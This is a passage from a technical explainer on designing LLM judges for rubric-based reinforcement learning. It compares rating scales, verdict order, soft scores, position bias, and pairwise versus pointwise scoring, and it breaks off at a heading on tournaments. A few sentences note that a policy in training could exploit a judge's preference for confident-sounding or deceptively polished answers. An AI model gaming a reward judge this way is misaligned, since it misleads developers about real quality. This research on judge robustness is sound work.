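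Ratings did not consistently improve accuracy, which Zhang and colleagues measured by comparing the judges' scores with the combined scores of three stronger models. Switching to ratings raised the 3B judge's accuracy in three of four settings but lowered the 20B judge's in all four, even though the 20B judge's ratings were better for training. With ratings, the judges' critiques also matched their scores less well in seven of eight settings. Ratings were more stable in seven of eight settings when the judge repeated the same call.

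Part of this may come from how Zhang and colleagues measured agreement. A wrong true-or-false verdict counts as entirely wrong, while a rating off by one point counts as 0.9 correct, so the accuracy and stability figures for the two formats are not quite comparable.

A more accurate judge can be less useful for training, because GRPO only uses the differences between rollouts in the same group. Suppose four rollouts deserve 6, 7, 8 and 9 for clarity, and a judge that is too harsh gives them 4, 5, 6 and 7. Every rating is wrong by two points, so the accuracy is 0.8. But subtracting the group's average removes the shared error, and the advantages are −1.34, −0.45, +0.45 and +1.34, in the right order. A true-or-false judge that correctly calls all four rollouts clear has an accuracy of 1.0, but all the advantages are 0, so the policy learns nothing about clarity from them.

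Zhang and colleagues measured how often this happens. Their tie rate is the share of a group's rollout pairs in which both rollouts have the same reward. If six of eight rollouts earn 0.8 and the others earn 0.6 and 0, then 15 of the 28 pairs tie, a rate of 54%. In the standard arrangement, 26% to 38% of pairs tied, and 3% to 8% of groups had eight identical rewards. Ratings lowered the tie rate in all eight combinations of policy, judge and subject, and reduced the number of groups with eight identical rewards in seven.

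However, ties can't be the whole explanation. In one medical run with the 20B judge, leaving out the critique raised the tie rate from 35% to 69% and the share of uniform groups from 6% to 39%. The policies trained without the critique still scored about as well on both medical tests, at 0.262 and 0.323 compared with 0.261 and 0.321 with it. With the 3B judge, putting the critique after the verdict increased ties in all four settings but produced better policies. Breaking a tie helps only if the new difference reflects quality, since even random scores would almost never tie.

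Letting a judge choose among finished answers tests more directly whether its scores rank them correctly. Zhang and colleagues had two untrained policies write up to 40 answers to each question, and a judge that could see the rubric gave each answer one overall score from 0 to 100. The highest-scoring answer beat a single sampled answer in all 32 settings, by an average of 7.8 points when the judge chose among four answers and 17.2 points when it chose among 40. The final grader used the same rubric as the judge, so this shows that two models rank answers similarly under one rubric, but not that people would agree with them.

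Scores also rose in all eight settings, by 1.1 to 22.8 points, when the policy revised its answer once using the judge's feedback. The judge's scores were less dependable for unfinished answers. Zhang and colleagues also let the judge decide, step by step, which partial answers the policy should continue. This improved most results, but with the smallest search and the 20B judge, Llama 3.1-8B's score on science questions fell from 55.1 to 40.5.

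### How many grades to use

*Binarization Flattens the Score Space* (Cole, 2026) gives a mathematical argument for having at least three grades. Cole treats a pass-or-fail verdict as the result of comparing a hidden score with a cutoff. Suppose the cutoff is 5 and three rollouts have hidden scores of 3, 6 and 7. If training moves every score to 1.5 times its original distance from the cutoff, the scores become 2, 6.5 and 8, but the verdicts are still fail, pass, pass. The developer can't detect the change from any number of such verdicts, even by looking at all the criteria together.

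A middle grade adds a second cutoff. If the hidden scores are normally distributed before and after a stretch of this kind, and both cutoffs stay fixed, the proportions of the grades always change. Cole checked this with a judge that scored mathematics and science answers on seven criteria. All 14 artificial stretches were detectable with three grades but not with pass-or-fail verdicts. Cole therefore recommends that judges report whether a rollout meets each criterion fully, partly or not at all, scored as 1, 0.5 or 0.

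The argument has limits. Cole constructed the stretches and did not find an exactly invisible one in ordinary training. The statistical model also did not fit the results on HealthBench, whose medical conversations are closer to the open-ended tasks for which developers need rubrics. Even a very fine scale cannot distinguish real improvement from a change of style that raises every criterion in the same proportions.

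How closely LLM judges agree with human raters can depend on the range of the grading scale. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, asked twelve graduate students and six models to score the same 150 items on three scales. Agreement between the two groups, where 1 is perfect, was 0.853 on a scale from 0 to 5, 0.840 from 0 to 100, and 0.805 from 0 to 10. Raters could use fractions on every scale, so the result concerns the range of numbers rather than the number of grades. The order varied by task, and on MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions, agreement was highest on the 0-to-10 scale.

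*PersistBench* (2026) compared scales from 5 to 10 points in a small test on 30 samples and found that three judges agreed with one another most on the 5-point scale. Exact agreement is easier with fewer options, but the 5-point scale also had the lowest variance after adjusting for scale length.

When the prompt describes each grade separately, the order of the descriptions also matters. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) compare the judge's task to a multiple-choice question. They shuffled the five grades so that each appeared equally often in every position, so an unbiased judge would choose each position 20% of the time. On a set of short stories, GPT-OSS-20B chose the first position 26% of the time, and Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, chose the last 29% of the time. GPT-OSS-120B had almost no bias. For five of six judges, the bias was weakest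 with three or five grades and stronger with two or nine. Averaging over a few random orders removes much of the problem. For judges that benefited at all, three orders gave about two-thirds of the benefit of ten.

These studies suggest a scale of about five grades, while training worked better with a scale from 0 to 10 than with true-or-false grades. The findings don't conflict, because Li and colleagues, *PersistBench* and Xu and colleagues measured agreement or bias without training policies, and Zhang and colleagues did not train with a 5-point scale. A shorter scale might well keep most of the benefit of ratings, but this would need testing.

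### Verdict first or critique first

Zhang and colleagues compared three arrangements and found that giving the verdict first and the critique afterwards produced the best policy, or tied for best, in 12 of 16 settings, although one might expect a judge to do better if it thinks before it decides.

A language model writes one token at a time, and each token depends on those before it, so a mistake in the critique can lead to a wrong verdict only if the critique comes first. Zhang and colleagues suggest this may explain why the verdict-first order did better, and the difference between the judges supports this explanation. With the 3B judge, whose critiques are presumably worse, the verdict-first order did better in all eight comparisons. With the 20B judge, it did better in four, worse in two and the same in two, and the average difference was close to zero.

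But harmful critiques were not the only cause. With the 3B judge, a verdict followed by a critique beat a verdict alone in seven of eight settings and tied in the other, although in both cases the judge decided without having read a critique. The only difference at that point was that one prompt had told the judge to justify its verdict afterwards. That instruction may change how the judge reads the rollout, but the experiment can't show this.

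The verdict-first order also had the highest accuracy in five of eight settings. It made judges more lenient than the critique-first order did. They accepted more rollouts that met a criterion, but also more that didn't.

Huang and colleagues' prompt puts the rationale before the scores. This is probably harmless with a capable judge, given the results for the 20B model. Developers who use a very small judge have more reason to put the scores first, and doing so requires nothing extra.

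### One criterion at a time

Scoring criteria separately takes 56 judge calls for a group of eight rollouts and a rubric of seven criteria, compared with eight if the judge scores all of a rollout's criteria at once. Zhang and colleagues found that scoring the criteria together gave a better policy in only 6 of 16 comparisons, lowered accuracy in 7 of 8 settings and increased the share of uniform groups in all 8.

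The damage was much greater with the small judge. On science questions, scoring everything at once raised the 3B judge's tie rate from 33% to 57% for one policy and from 26% to 64% for the other. For the second policy, every reward was the same within a third of the groups. With the 20B judge, tie rates rose by at most seven percentage points.

A criterion's position also affected its score. When given the whole rubric, the 3B judge marked criteria "true" more often at every position, but the increase was much larger at the beginning and in the middle than near the end. Two equally difficult criteria could therefore get different scores only because of their positions in the list. The shifts were much smaller for the 20B judge. Xu and colleagues likewise found that changing the order of criteria within one prompt changed the scores.

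In the lighthouse example, the judge might rate clarity differently if it came before accuracy. A developer can shuffle the criteria between calls so that no criterion always has the favourable place, but a general impression of the answer can still affect all the scores.

Zhang and colleagues repeated their comparisons with a larger policy, using Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as both policy and judge. Scoring all criteria at once did better in two of four tests and worse in two. Ratings did better in three of four, and putting the verdict before the critique also did better than the reverse order in three. These comparisons use the highest score from any point in training, so they are less reliable than the averages for the smaller policies. Still, they suggest that a developer with a reasonably strong judge can score a whole rubric in one call without losing much.

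### Scores from the probabilities of "Yes" and "No"

A developer can get finer scores from a yes-or-no judge without changing the scale. Before a language model writes a word, it computes a probability for every possible next token. The written verdict is one draw from these probabilities and discards the rest. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) uses them to calculate a *soft score*:

$$\text{soft score} = \frac{Y}{Y + N}$$

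Here Y and N are the total probabilities of all tokens that express "yes" and "no", since a model may spell each word in several ways.

Suppose the judge assigns a probability of 60% to "Yes", 20% to "No" and 20% to other tokens when scoring one rollout for clarity. The soft score is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75. For a second rollout, the judge assigns 45% to "Yes" and 40% to "No", which gives 0.53. If the judge wrote only the more likely word, both rollouts would get a "Yes" and tie.

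Xie and colleagues calculate the same quantity differently. They subtract log P(No) from log P(Yes) and use the sigmoid function σ to map the difference to a value between 0 and 1. When each verdict is a single token, this simplifies to P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No)).

The same method works for ratings. If a judge assigns a 30% probability to a rating of 7, 50% to 8 and 20% to 9, the expected rating is 7.9. *RubricRefine* (2026) uses expected ratings on a 20-point scale, lettered A to T, to choose among several attempts at a task that requires software tools. On one test, this consistently beat the ordinary way of choosing the best attempt.

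Soft scores require access to the judge's token probabilities, which some providers don't offer. *RubricRefine* could not use soft scores with OpenAI's o3-mini, and *Auditing the Judge* mentions a commercial service that returns only the 20 most likely tokens. A soft score of 0.75 for clarity means that the judge is fairly confident the text is clear, while a rating of 7.5 means that the text is fairly clear. A judge that is certain a text is only just clear enough could therefore give it a soft score near 1.

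### How small judges fare

Xie and colleagues compared written verdicts and soft scores in Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. They also tested a third method, a *probe*, which doesn't use the model's output. As a model processes the prompt, it represents each token internally as a long list of numbers. The probe is a simple classifier that uses the last token's list to predict whether the rollout meets the criterion. Xie and colleagues trained the probes on GPT-4o's verdicts and left the language model unchanged.

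They tested the three methods on two sets of answers. For PointRubric, which has 4,168 answers to general questions, the table gives the percentage of verdicts that match GPT-4o's, with hard rules counting three times as much as other criteria. For RaR-Science-Static, which has 3,000 answers to science questions, the table gives F1 scores out of 100. These scores balance performance on criteria the answers meet and criteria they don't.

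| Judge | General: written | General: soft | General: probe | Science: written | Science: soft | Science: probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 37.0 | 58.2 | 80.2 | 41.3 | 43.3 | 79.3 |
| 1.7B | 51.8 | 76.6 | 87.5 | 44.3 | 44.9 | 83.5 |
| 4B | 79.0 | 89.3 | 91.3 | 49.6 | 73.8 | 85.1 |
| 8B | 88.8 | 90.7 | 91.4 | 60.9 | 75.6 | 86.4 |

Soft scores beat written verdicts in every row, but on science questions they barely helped the two smallest models. The probe's results show that even these models contained most of the information they needed but did not express it in their "Yes" or "No" answers. The comparison somewhat favours the probe, because it learned from GPT-4o's verdicts and the other two methods did not. Training the 1.7B model to write such verdicts raised its written score from 51.8 to 90.2 on general questions and from 44.3 to 70.8 on science questions.

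Xie and colleagues then used some of these judges to train a policy with 4 billion parameters. They didn't try soft scores from "Yes" and "No" as rewards. With the 1.7B probe as judge, the policy's score on science questions rose from 0.232 to 0.643. With written verdicts from the 8B model, it reached 0.594, and that judge needed 10.7 times as much computing time. The probe had learned from GPT-4o, which also graded the policies, so the probe-trained policy may have had an advantage. In a blind check, members of the research team preferred the probe-trained policy to the untrained one in 72 of 100 cases, but they didn't compare it with the policy trained on written verdicts.

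The most accurate judge was again not the most useful for training. The 8B probe agreed with GPT-4o more often than any other untuned judge on both sets of answers, but the policy trained with it scored 0.506, the lowest of the five. Xie and colleagues found that the larger probes gave more rollouts scores near the maximum, which left less variation within each group for GRPO to use.

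## Scoring one rollout beside another

The judge prompt in the previous section contains two rollouts, but a rubric can also be applied to one. In *pointwise scoring*, the judge sees only the rollout it is scoring, while in *pairwise scoring* it also sees another rollout to compare it with. Comparison makes small differences easier to notice, which matters when all the rollouts come from the same policy. But it also lets the scores depend on factors unrelated to quality, such as which rollout comes first.

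### Why a score needs two indices

Huang and colleagues write the result of a pairwise judgement as

$$s_{i,j} = J(x, y_i, y_j; C)$$

Here J is the judge, x is the user's prompt, C is the rubric, y_i is the rollout being scored and y_j is the reference rollout. The score vector of rollout i when the judge sees it beside rollout j is s_{i,j}, and the score vector of rollout j beside rollout i is s_{j,i}. For the two lighthouse stories, s_{A,B} = (0, 9, 9) and s_{B,A} = (10, 6, 5). In practice, one call to the judge returns both vectors, although the notation writes them as separate judgements.

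The score needs a second index because the same rollout can get different scores beside different references. Story B earned 5 for clarity next to A, which explains everything in simple words. Next to a third story full of optical jargon, B might earn a 7. A reference can also expose a mistake. A judge that has little knowledge of lighthouse lenses could miss B's error when reading B alone, but if A describes the lens differently, the judge has a reason to consider which is right. It may still choose the wrong one, since nobody has checked the reference either.

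### Position bias

A judge has *position bias* if its verdict depends on where something appears in the prompt. In pointwise scoring, judges favour grades at certain places in the rubric. Xu and colleagues found that shuffling the grades brought scores closer to human ones mainly for judges with a strong bias. In pairwise scoring, the order of the two rollouts can also affect the verdict.

This effect can be very large. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) asked judges to choose the better of two long texts, then swapped the texts and asked again. The table gives the percentage of pairs on which a judge contradicted itself by choosing the same position both times.

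| Judge | Creative writing | Medical reviews |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 78.7 | 48.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 62.0 | 45.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 46.0 | 55.6 |
| Qwen3-Max | 43.0 | 38.9 |
| Qwen3-32B, with extended reasoning | 21.3 | 37.8 |
| GLM-5.1 | 17.9 | 33.3 |
| Qwen3-32B, without it | 16.0 | 21.1 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 10.6 | 23.3 |

A judge that picked at random would contradict itself on half the pairs. GPT-4o-mini contradicted itself far more often than that on creative writing, so position must have decided most of its verdicts. GPT-5.2, a much stronger model, contradicted itself on about half the pairs in both sets.

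A consistent judge can still be inaccurate. Kimi-K2.6 was the most consistent judge of creative writing, but it agreed with people's preferences only 55.9% of the time. Qwen3-Max gave inconsistent verdicts four times as often and agreed with people slightly more, at 58.8%. The judges in the swapping test had no rubric, and separate criteria might make them more consistent. But on creative writing, a rubric raised their average agreement with people only from 57.7% to 57.8%.

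A count of contradictions doesn't show how large they are. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) measures the gap between the judgements from the two orders as a plain average and as an average of squares, which gives large gaps more weight. When the judge wrote no reasoning before its verdict, the plain average was sometimes larger, but the average of squares was always smaller. Written reasoning therefore seems to produce some of the most extreme reversals.

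### Two remedies

The most common remedy is to judge each pair in both orders and average the scores, as Huang and colleagues do. Suppose two stories both deserve 7 for clarity, but the judge adds a point to whichever comes first. The first call gives them 8 and 7, and the second gives them 7 and 8. Both average 7.5, so the bias raises each score by half a point without favouring either story. If the judge accepts a rollout on a hard rule in one order and rejects it in the other, averaging produces a 5.

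Xu, Zuo and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Pairwise Framework for RLHF*, average probabilities instead of scores. Their reward model answers "yes" or "no" when asked whether one answer is better than another. The reward for an answer y, compared with a reference answer y*, is

$$r = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\big[P(\text{yes} \mid \text{is } y \text{ better than } y^*?) + P(\text{no} \mid \text{is } y^* \text{ better than } y?)\big]$$

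If y and y* are identical, the two questions are the same, so the probabilities of "yes" and "no" add up to 1 and the reward is exactly 0.5, even if the model favors "yes" or the first answer. Averaging two estimates also reduces random noise. Xu, Zuo and colleagues addressed the bias when training the reward model as well, by including every pair in both orders and penalizing inconsistent answers.

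*Open Rubric System* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter rule. It accepts a preference only if the same rollout wins in both orders, and otherwise labels the pair "Same". If A leads by 2 points in one order and trails by 0.5 in the other, averaging leaves A ahead by 0.75, while the stricter rule records a tie. The stricter rule may discard a real lead, but it also stops the policy from learning from preferences that reverse when the order is swapped.

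It discards a lot of information. During one training run, the share of "Same" verdicts rose from about 30% to 45% by step 70 and then levelled off. The same judge gave this verdict on only 6% to 20% of pairs in four public benchmarks. Jia and colleagues plausibly attribute the difference to the similarity of rollouts from a single policy. They consider the loss acceptable because their training procedure already drops groups that carry little information, and because the alternative, a majority vote over many calls, would be too slow.

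### From two score lists to a win or a loss

Huang and colleagues turn a pair of score vectors into a reward in three steps. They begin with the weighted sum of each list and subtract one sum from the other:

$$S_{i,j} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\, s_{i,j}^{(k)}, \qquad \Delta_{i,j} = S_{i,j} - S_{j,i}$$

The difference Δ_{i,j} is the *margin* of rollout i over rollout j. Next, a threshold τ sorts the margin into one of five outcomes:

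$$\Phi_\tau(\Delta) = \begin{cases} \pm 2 & \text{if } |\Delta| \ge \tau \quad \text{(clear win or loss)} \\ \pm 1 & \text{if } 0 < |\Delta| < \tau \quad \text{(narrow win or loss)} \\ 0 & \text{if } \Delta = 0 \quad \text{(tie)} \end{cases}$$

The outcome has the same sign as the margin. A rollout's reward is the sum of its outcomes against the other rollouts in the group. For example, a clear win (+2), a narrow win (+1) and a narrow loss (−1) give a reward of 2.

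Suppose the lighthouse rubric gives the first-person rule a weight of 0.2 and accuracy and clarity 0.4 each, and that swapping the stories doesn't change the scores. Story A totals 0 + 3.6 + 3.6 = 7.2, and story B totals 2 + 2.4 + 2 = 6.4. The margin of 0.8 is below the threshold of 1 that Huang and colleagues used in training, so A wins narrowly and gets +1, while B gets −1.

So A wins even though it ignores the request to speak as a lighthouse keeper. It loses 2 points for breaking the rule but gains 1.2 from its lead in accuracy and 1.6 from its lead in clarity. The third-person profile of Tong Chi Ming ranked first under the original weights in much the same way. Showing the judge a story that follows the rule doesn't help if the weights let other qualities make up for breaking it.

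### What the margin cancels

If a judge is equally lenient towards both rollouts, the leniency cancels in the margin. Suppose the judge had added a point to every accuracy and clarity score. A would have (0, 10, 10) and a total of 8.0, B would have (10, 7, 6) and a total of 7.2, and the margin would still be 0.8. Huang and colleagues prove more generally that adding the same constant to all scores on a criterion changes no margin, provided the new scores stay within the scale.

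If the judge were too generous by two points instead of one, A's scores would be capped at (0, 10, 10) while B's rose to (10, 8, 7). Both would total 8.0, erasing A's lead. Leniency is therefore harmless only while the better rollout's scores have room to rise, which becomes less common as the policy improves.

Subtracting the group's average, as GRPO does, also removes leniency that affects all rollouts equally. The margin can also help when the judge's strictness varies from call to call. If the judge is lenient in one call and strict in the next, it may reverse the order of two stories that it scores separately, whereas scores given in the same call tend to rise or fall together. Xu, Zuo and colleagues make a related point about prompts, arguing that a model that only compares two answers doesn't need a scale that means the same thing for every kind of task.

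### What the outcomes discard

Sorting margins into five outcomes discards their exact size. A lead of 0.01 counts as much as a lead of 0.99, and a lead of 1 counts as much as a lead of 9. Suppose four rollouts have weighted totals of 9.0, 7.0, 6.9 and 6.8, regardless of which reference they are scored beside, and the judge compares every pair. The table shows the rewards and resulting advantages, next to the advantages calculated directly from the totals.

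| Weighted total | Sum of outcomes | Advantage from outcomes | Advantage from totals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.0 | +6 | +1.60 | +1.73 |
| 7.0 | 0 | 0.00 | −0.47 |
| 6.9 | −2 | −0.53 | −0.58 |
| 6.8 | −4 | −1.07 | −0.69 |

Outcomes keep the order of the rollouts but lose the distances between them. The three weaker rollouts are nearly tied, so the totals give them similar advantages. With outcomes, the same differences of 0.1 push the last rollout down hard but not the second. If those differences are noise, the policy is being trained on it.

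In return, the outcomes limit the effect of one badly wrong score, since no single comparison can contribute more than 2 points. This tradeoff is probably worthwhile if the judge makes occasional large errors, but not if it makes many small ones. Allowing ties does little to reduce the effect of small errors, because a tie requires a margin of exactly zero.

### Criteria written for the pair

Open Rubric System, which Jia and colleagues at Alibaba published in February 2026, goes further in the direction of comparison. The judge doesn't give either rollout a score of its own. It starts by listing the main differences between the two, and then writes weighted criteria for this pair, following a general guideline that stays the same for all pairs. For each criterion it gives a comparative score v_k from −2 to 2, where a positive number means that rollout i is better than rollout j. A program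 then computes the weighted average:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{\sum_{k} w_k v_k}{\sum_{k} w_k}$$

This s_{ij} is a single number, unlike the similar-looking s_{i,j} in Huang and colleagues' procedure, which is a list. For the lighthouse stories, the judge might give story A −2 for the first-person rule, +1 for accuracy and +1 for clarity. With the same weights as before, the result is −0.4 + 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.4, so A wins again. Requirements that a program can check, such as a word limit, are scored separately from the comparison and add or subtract a fixed amount.

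Criteria are written this late because nobody can know in advance what will distinguish two particular answers. If both stories describe the lens correctly, a criterion about accuracy doesn't help the judge choose between them. A child might still enjoy one more because it is funnier, even if no rubric mentions humour.

Jia and colleagues tested the method on four benchmarks in which the better answer is known. They used Qwen3-235B as the judge, without any special training. The table gives its accuracy in percent. "PPE, Chinese" contains Chinese conversations from the chatbot votes described earlier.

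| Version | RewardBench v2 | PPE, Chinese | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointwise | 86.1 | 76.2 | 91.1 | 90.9 | 86.1 |
| Criteria written from the prompt alone | 86.2 | 75.5 | – | – | – |
| Pairwise, without listing differences | 88.9 | 80.6 | 91.8 | 88.5 | 87.5 |
| Full pairwise method | 90.7 | 82.3 | 93.0 | 91.6 | 89.4 |

The full method beat the pointwise version on every benchmark, by 3.3 points on average. The gain was largest on PPE (6.1 points), where people voted for the answer they preferred, and smallest on JudgeBench (0.7 points), where one answer is objectively correct. This fits the idea that comparison helps most with matters of taste.

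But when the judge wrote its criteria from the prompt alone, accuracy was about the same as with pointwise scoring. That suggests most of the benefit comes from fitting the criteria to the two answers, not from seeing both while scoring. If so, the results give little support for pairwise scoring with a fixed rubric, which is what Huang and colleagues use. The evidence is thin because it covers only two of the four benchmarks.

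A judge that writes criteria for a pair after reading both answers may already favour one and choose criteria to match. Jia and colleagues hope that listing the differences first reduces this bias, but acknowledge they can't rule it out. The criteria also change from pair to pair, so A could beat B on one set, B could beat C on another, and C could beat A on a third.

### Does pairwise scoring train a better policy?

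Jia and colleagues also trained the same in-house model with three different rewards and kept all other settings fixed. The scalar reward model is the older kind, which gives each answer a single score.

| Test | Scalar reward model | Pointwise rubric | Pairwise rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (following instructions) | 82.3 | 82.7 | 83.0 |
| IFScale (following instructions) | 54.8 | 56.2 | 59.0 |
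| EQ-Bench (emotional intelligence) | 82.2 | 81.6 | 81.2 |
| JudgeMark-v2 (judging creative writing) | 43.8 | 49.4 | 54.4 |
| Chinese SimpleQA (factual questions) | 78.9 | 77.2 | 79.1 |
| Average | 68.4 | 69.4 | 71.3 |

The averages favour the pairwise reward, but they depend heavily on JudgeMark-v2. Without it, they would be 74.6 for the old reward model, 74.4 for the pointwise rubric and 75.6 for the pairwise reward. The score on EQ-Bench, arguably the test closest to the open-ended conversation for which developers want these rewards, fell by a point. With a single policy model, differences of about a point could easily be chance. Still, the pairwise reward did better than the pointwise one on four of the five tests, including both tests of following instructions.

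### The case for scoring rollouts alone

The most obvious argument for pointwise scoring is that it takes less compute. A pointwise judge needs one call per rollout, while the number of calls needed to compare all pairs grows with the square of the group's size. Even with one reference per rollout, pairwise judging takes a lot of compute. In Jia and colleagues' training run, the judge ran on 128 GPUs, and scoring took 45% of each step's time, compared with 33% for generating the rollouts.

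In *IRPM*, Song, Xie and colleagues (2026) argue that a pointwise judge can do nearly as well as a pairwise one with much less computation. They trained one on about 21,000 pairs in which people had preferred one answer. For each pair, the judge scored the two answers separately, four times each. It earned a reward each time it scored the preferred answer above the rejected answer's average, or the rejected answer below the preferred answer's average.

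On RM-Bench and JudgeBench, this pointwise judge averaged 77.1%, and a pairwise judge with the same base model and training data averaged 77.7%. The pairwise judge scored higher on RM-Bench (84.3% to 79.6%) but lower on JudgeBench (71.1% to 74.6%). When Song and colleagues used the pointwise judge to train a policy, judging took 210 seconds per step, compared with 560 for the pairwise judge RM-R1. Training the pointwise judge took an extra 22 hours, but using it then saved 61 hours.

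Training with the pointwise judge, which needs less computing time, also produced a good policy. Qwen2.5-7B rose from 47.9% to 54.0% on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, and did better than when trained with the pairwise judge RRM. When Song and colleagues averaged four scores per rollout, which took as much computing time as the pairwise judges, the policy reached 56.6% and also beat the one trained with RM-R1. Averaging helps partly because it breaks ties. The pointwise judge gave both answers the same score on 8.2% of benchmark pairs, but on only 2.3% when it averaged two scores. These judges gave overall scores without a list of criteria, and exam questions have right answers, so the result may not apply to stories or advice.

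Comparative scores also don't show absolute quality. A margin of 0.8 could come from two excellent stories or two terrible ones. If every rollout is compared with every other, each win is matched by a loss, so the average win-or-loss reward stays at zero throughout training, whether the policy improves or collapses. Huang and colleagues avoid this problem because their judge returns two full score lists, which still show how close each criterion is to saturation. The comparative scores in Open Rubric System don't contain this information.

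### When comparison amplifies a bias

The strongest evidence against pairwise judging comes from tests of whether an answer's style can mislead the judge. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) took pairs of answers and had a model rewrite the one the judge had ranked lower so that it sounded more assertive, used longer and more complicated language, or flattered the user. Across four open judges, the preference switched to the rewritten answer in about 35% of cases when the judge compared the answers directly, and in about 9% when it scored each on a scale from 1 to 7.

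Tripathi and colleagues had already combined the results from both orders, so position bias can't explain the difference. Judging both orders doesn't correct for a judge's preference for the more confident answer, which a policy in training could exploit by learning to sound confident.

The pairwise judges also avoided ties. Tripathi and colleagues gave them answers that followed formatting instructions equally well and asked them to assess only that. The judges declared a tie in 2% to 7% of direct comparisons, whereas answers scored separately got identical scores in 85% to 93% of cases. A judge that looks for a difference between equally good answers may choose by tone. The flip rates can include correct changes of verdict, because rewriting an answer can change its real quality. The judges were Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models, which are now old, and they chose an overall winner without scoring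 separate criteria.

Comparing two answers isn't always worse than scoring each one alone. In *The Comparative Trap*, Jeong, Park and colleagues (2024) tested judges on ordinary pairs of answers and on deceptive ones, in which one answer looks good but doesn't do what the user asked. The table shows the percentage of pairs on which each judge agreed with people. In the last column, the judge critiqued each answer in a separate call, then compared the answers using both critiques.

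| Judge | Ordinary: alone | Ordinary: together | Deceptive: alone | Deceptive: together | Deceptive: critiques first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 51.6 | 60.7 | 52.4 | 36.1 | 54.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 61.7 | 67.2 | 78.1 | 68.0 | 78.1 |
| GPT-4 | 54.6 | 67.9 | 82.8 | 77.7 | 80.9 |
| GPT-4o | 52.3 | 69.4 | 87.8 | 85.9 | 86.2 |

All four judges did better with direct comparison on ordinary answers and worse on deceptive ones. The loss on deceptive answers shrank from 16 points for the weakest judge to 2 for the strongest, so it may matter little for current models. The gain on ordinary answers is also less certain, because the pointwise judge gave plain ratings there, which often tie. On the deceptive pairs, Jeong and colleagues used finer pointwise scores based on token probabilities, so some of the contrast between ordinary and deceptive answers may come from this difference in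 scoring.

Jeong and colleagues read the judges' explanations for 100 wrong choices and found that 64 correctly described what was wrong with the worse answer, even though the judge had chosen it. Scoring each criterion separately and adding up the scores with a program might prevent some of these mistakes, because the judge no longer makes the final choice.

Writing the critiques in separate calls recovered most or all of the loss on deceptive pairs for three of the judges, but GPT-4o regained only 0.3 of the 1.9 points it had lost. The method requires an extra call per rollout, though a developer can reuse each critique in every comparison involving that rollout. Asking for separate critiques within a single call, with both answers in view, helped GPT-4o-mini much less, and it reached only 68.7%. Huang and colleagues' prompt similarly shows the judge both rollouts and tells it to evaluate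 them independently. With a weak judge, that instruction may not be enough to keep one rollout from affecting the other's scores.

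## Which rollout serves as the reference

Comparing every pair in a group of eight rollouts takes 56 judge calls per prompt, because there are 28 pairs and each is judged in both orders to cancel position bias. Comparing one reference rollout with the other seven takes 14. If each criterion has its own call, a rubric of seven criteria requires 392 and 98 calls instead. The gap widens as groups grow. For the 64 rollouts that *DeepSeekMath* drew per question, comparing all pairs would take 4,032 calls and using a single reference would take 126, assuming one call per comparison.

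A design with fewer comparisons is useful only if it ranks the rollouts about as well as the full set would. How well it ranks them depends heavily on how good the reference is relative to the rollouts and on whether the reference improves along with the policy.

### Every rollout against every other

Huang and colleagues compare every pair of rollouts and add up each rollout's outcomes. One odd comparison does little harm, because a rollout that looks bad beside one other is still compared with six more. In *RRC*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) include a version with a simpler reward of 0.1 for each other rollout that a rollout beats. Their formula for the number of comparisons among m rollouts, m(m − 1)/2, is quadratic, although they describe the growth as m log m.

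### One rollout drawn at random

Jia, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Writing-Zero*, use a much cheaper method for creative writing. The policy writes a group of answers, and a program picks one at random as the reference. A judge trained for this task compares the other answers with it one by one. For each pair it writes a critique and gives both texts a score from 0 to 10. The reward of answer i is

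$$R_i = \begin{cases} +1 & \text{if } S_i > S_{\text{ref}} \text{ in every vote} \\ -1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where S_i and S_ref are the two scores, and a vote is one run of the judge on the pair. This reward serves directly as the advantage. GRPO would subtract the group's average first, but here the advantages already average to zero over many draws.

To see why, take four stories, A (best) to D (worst), and a judge that always ranks them correctly. Each row of the table shows one possible draw.

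| Reference | A | B | C | D | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | −1 | −1 | −1 | −3 |
| B | +1 | – | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| C | +1 | +1 | – | −1 | +1 |
| D | +1 | +1 | +1 | – | +3 |

Every pair appears twice, once with each story as the reference. The better story's +1 cancels the worse story's −1, so the whole table sums to zero if every comparison has a clear winner. The columns sum to +3, +1, −1 and −3, which ranks the stories correctly. A tie or a split vote counts as −1 whichever story is the reference, so frequent ties would pull the average below zero.

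In any one training step, though, the policy learns from a single row. If the reference is A, the update makes all the other stories less likely, including the second best, and does not distinguish B from D. If the reference is D, the update makes all the others more likely. Jia and colleagues worry that the policy would then overfit to superficial features of the reference, so they discard a group when its rewards are too one-sided, which for 16 answers means that at least 13 rewards have the same sign. A perfectly consistent judge would trigger this rule whenever the reference was among the three best or three worst answers, which is more than a third of the time. Real judges are noisier and would trigger it less often, but the judge calls used on discarded groups still reduce the saving.

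Qwen3-32B-Base rose from 1.23 to 3.84 on an in-house writing test when trained this way, but only to 2.83 when trained with GRPO and a scalar reward model. The pairwise judge was less accurate than the scalar model, picking the preferred text in 57.5% of creative-writing pairs compared with 64.7%. When training started from a model that already wrote well, the gap was smaller, with 3.93 for the pairwise method and 3.69 for the scalar one. Human raters preferred the pairwise-trained version on 28 of 166 prompts and the other on 18, and saw no difference on 120. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of the random reference, because the judge, the reward and the algorithm all changed together.

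### Tournaments

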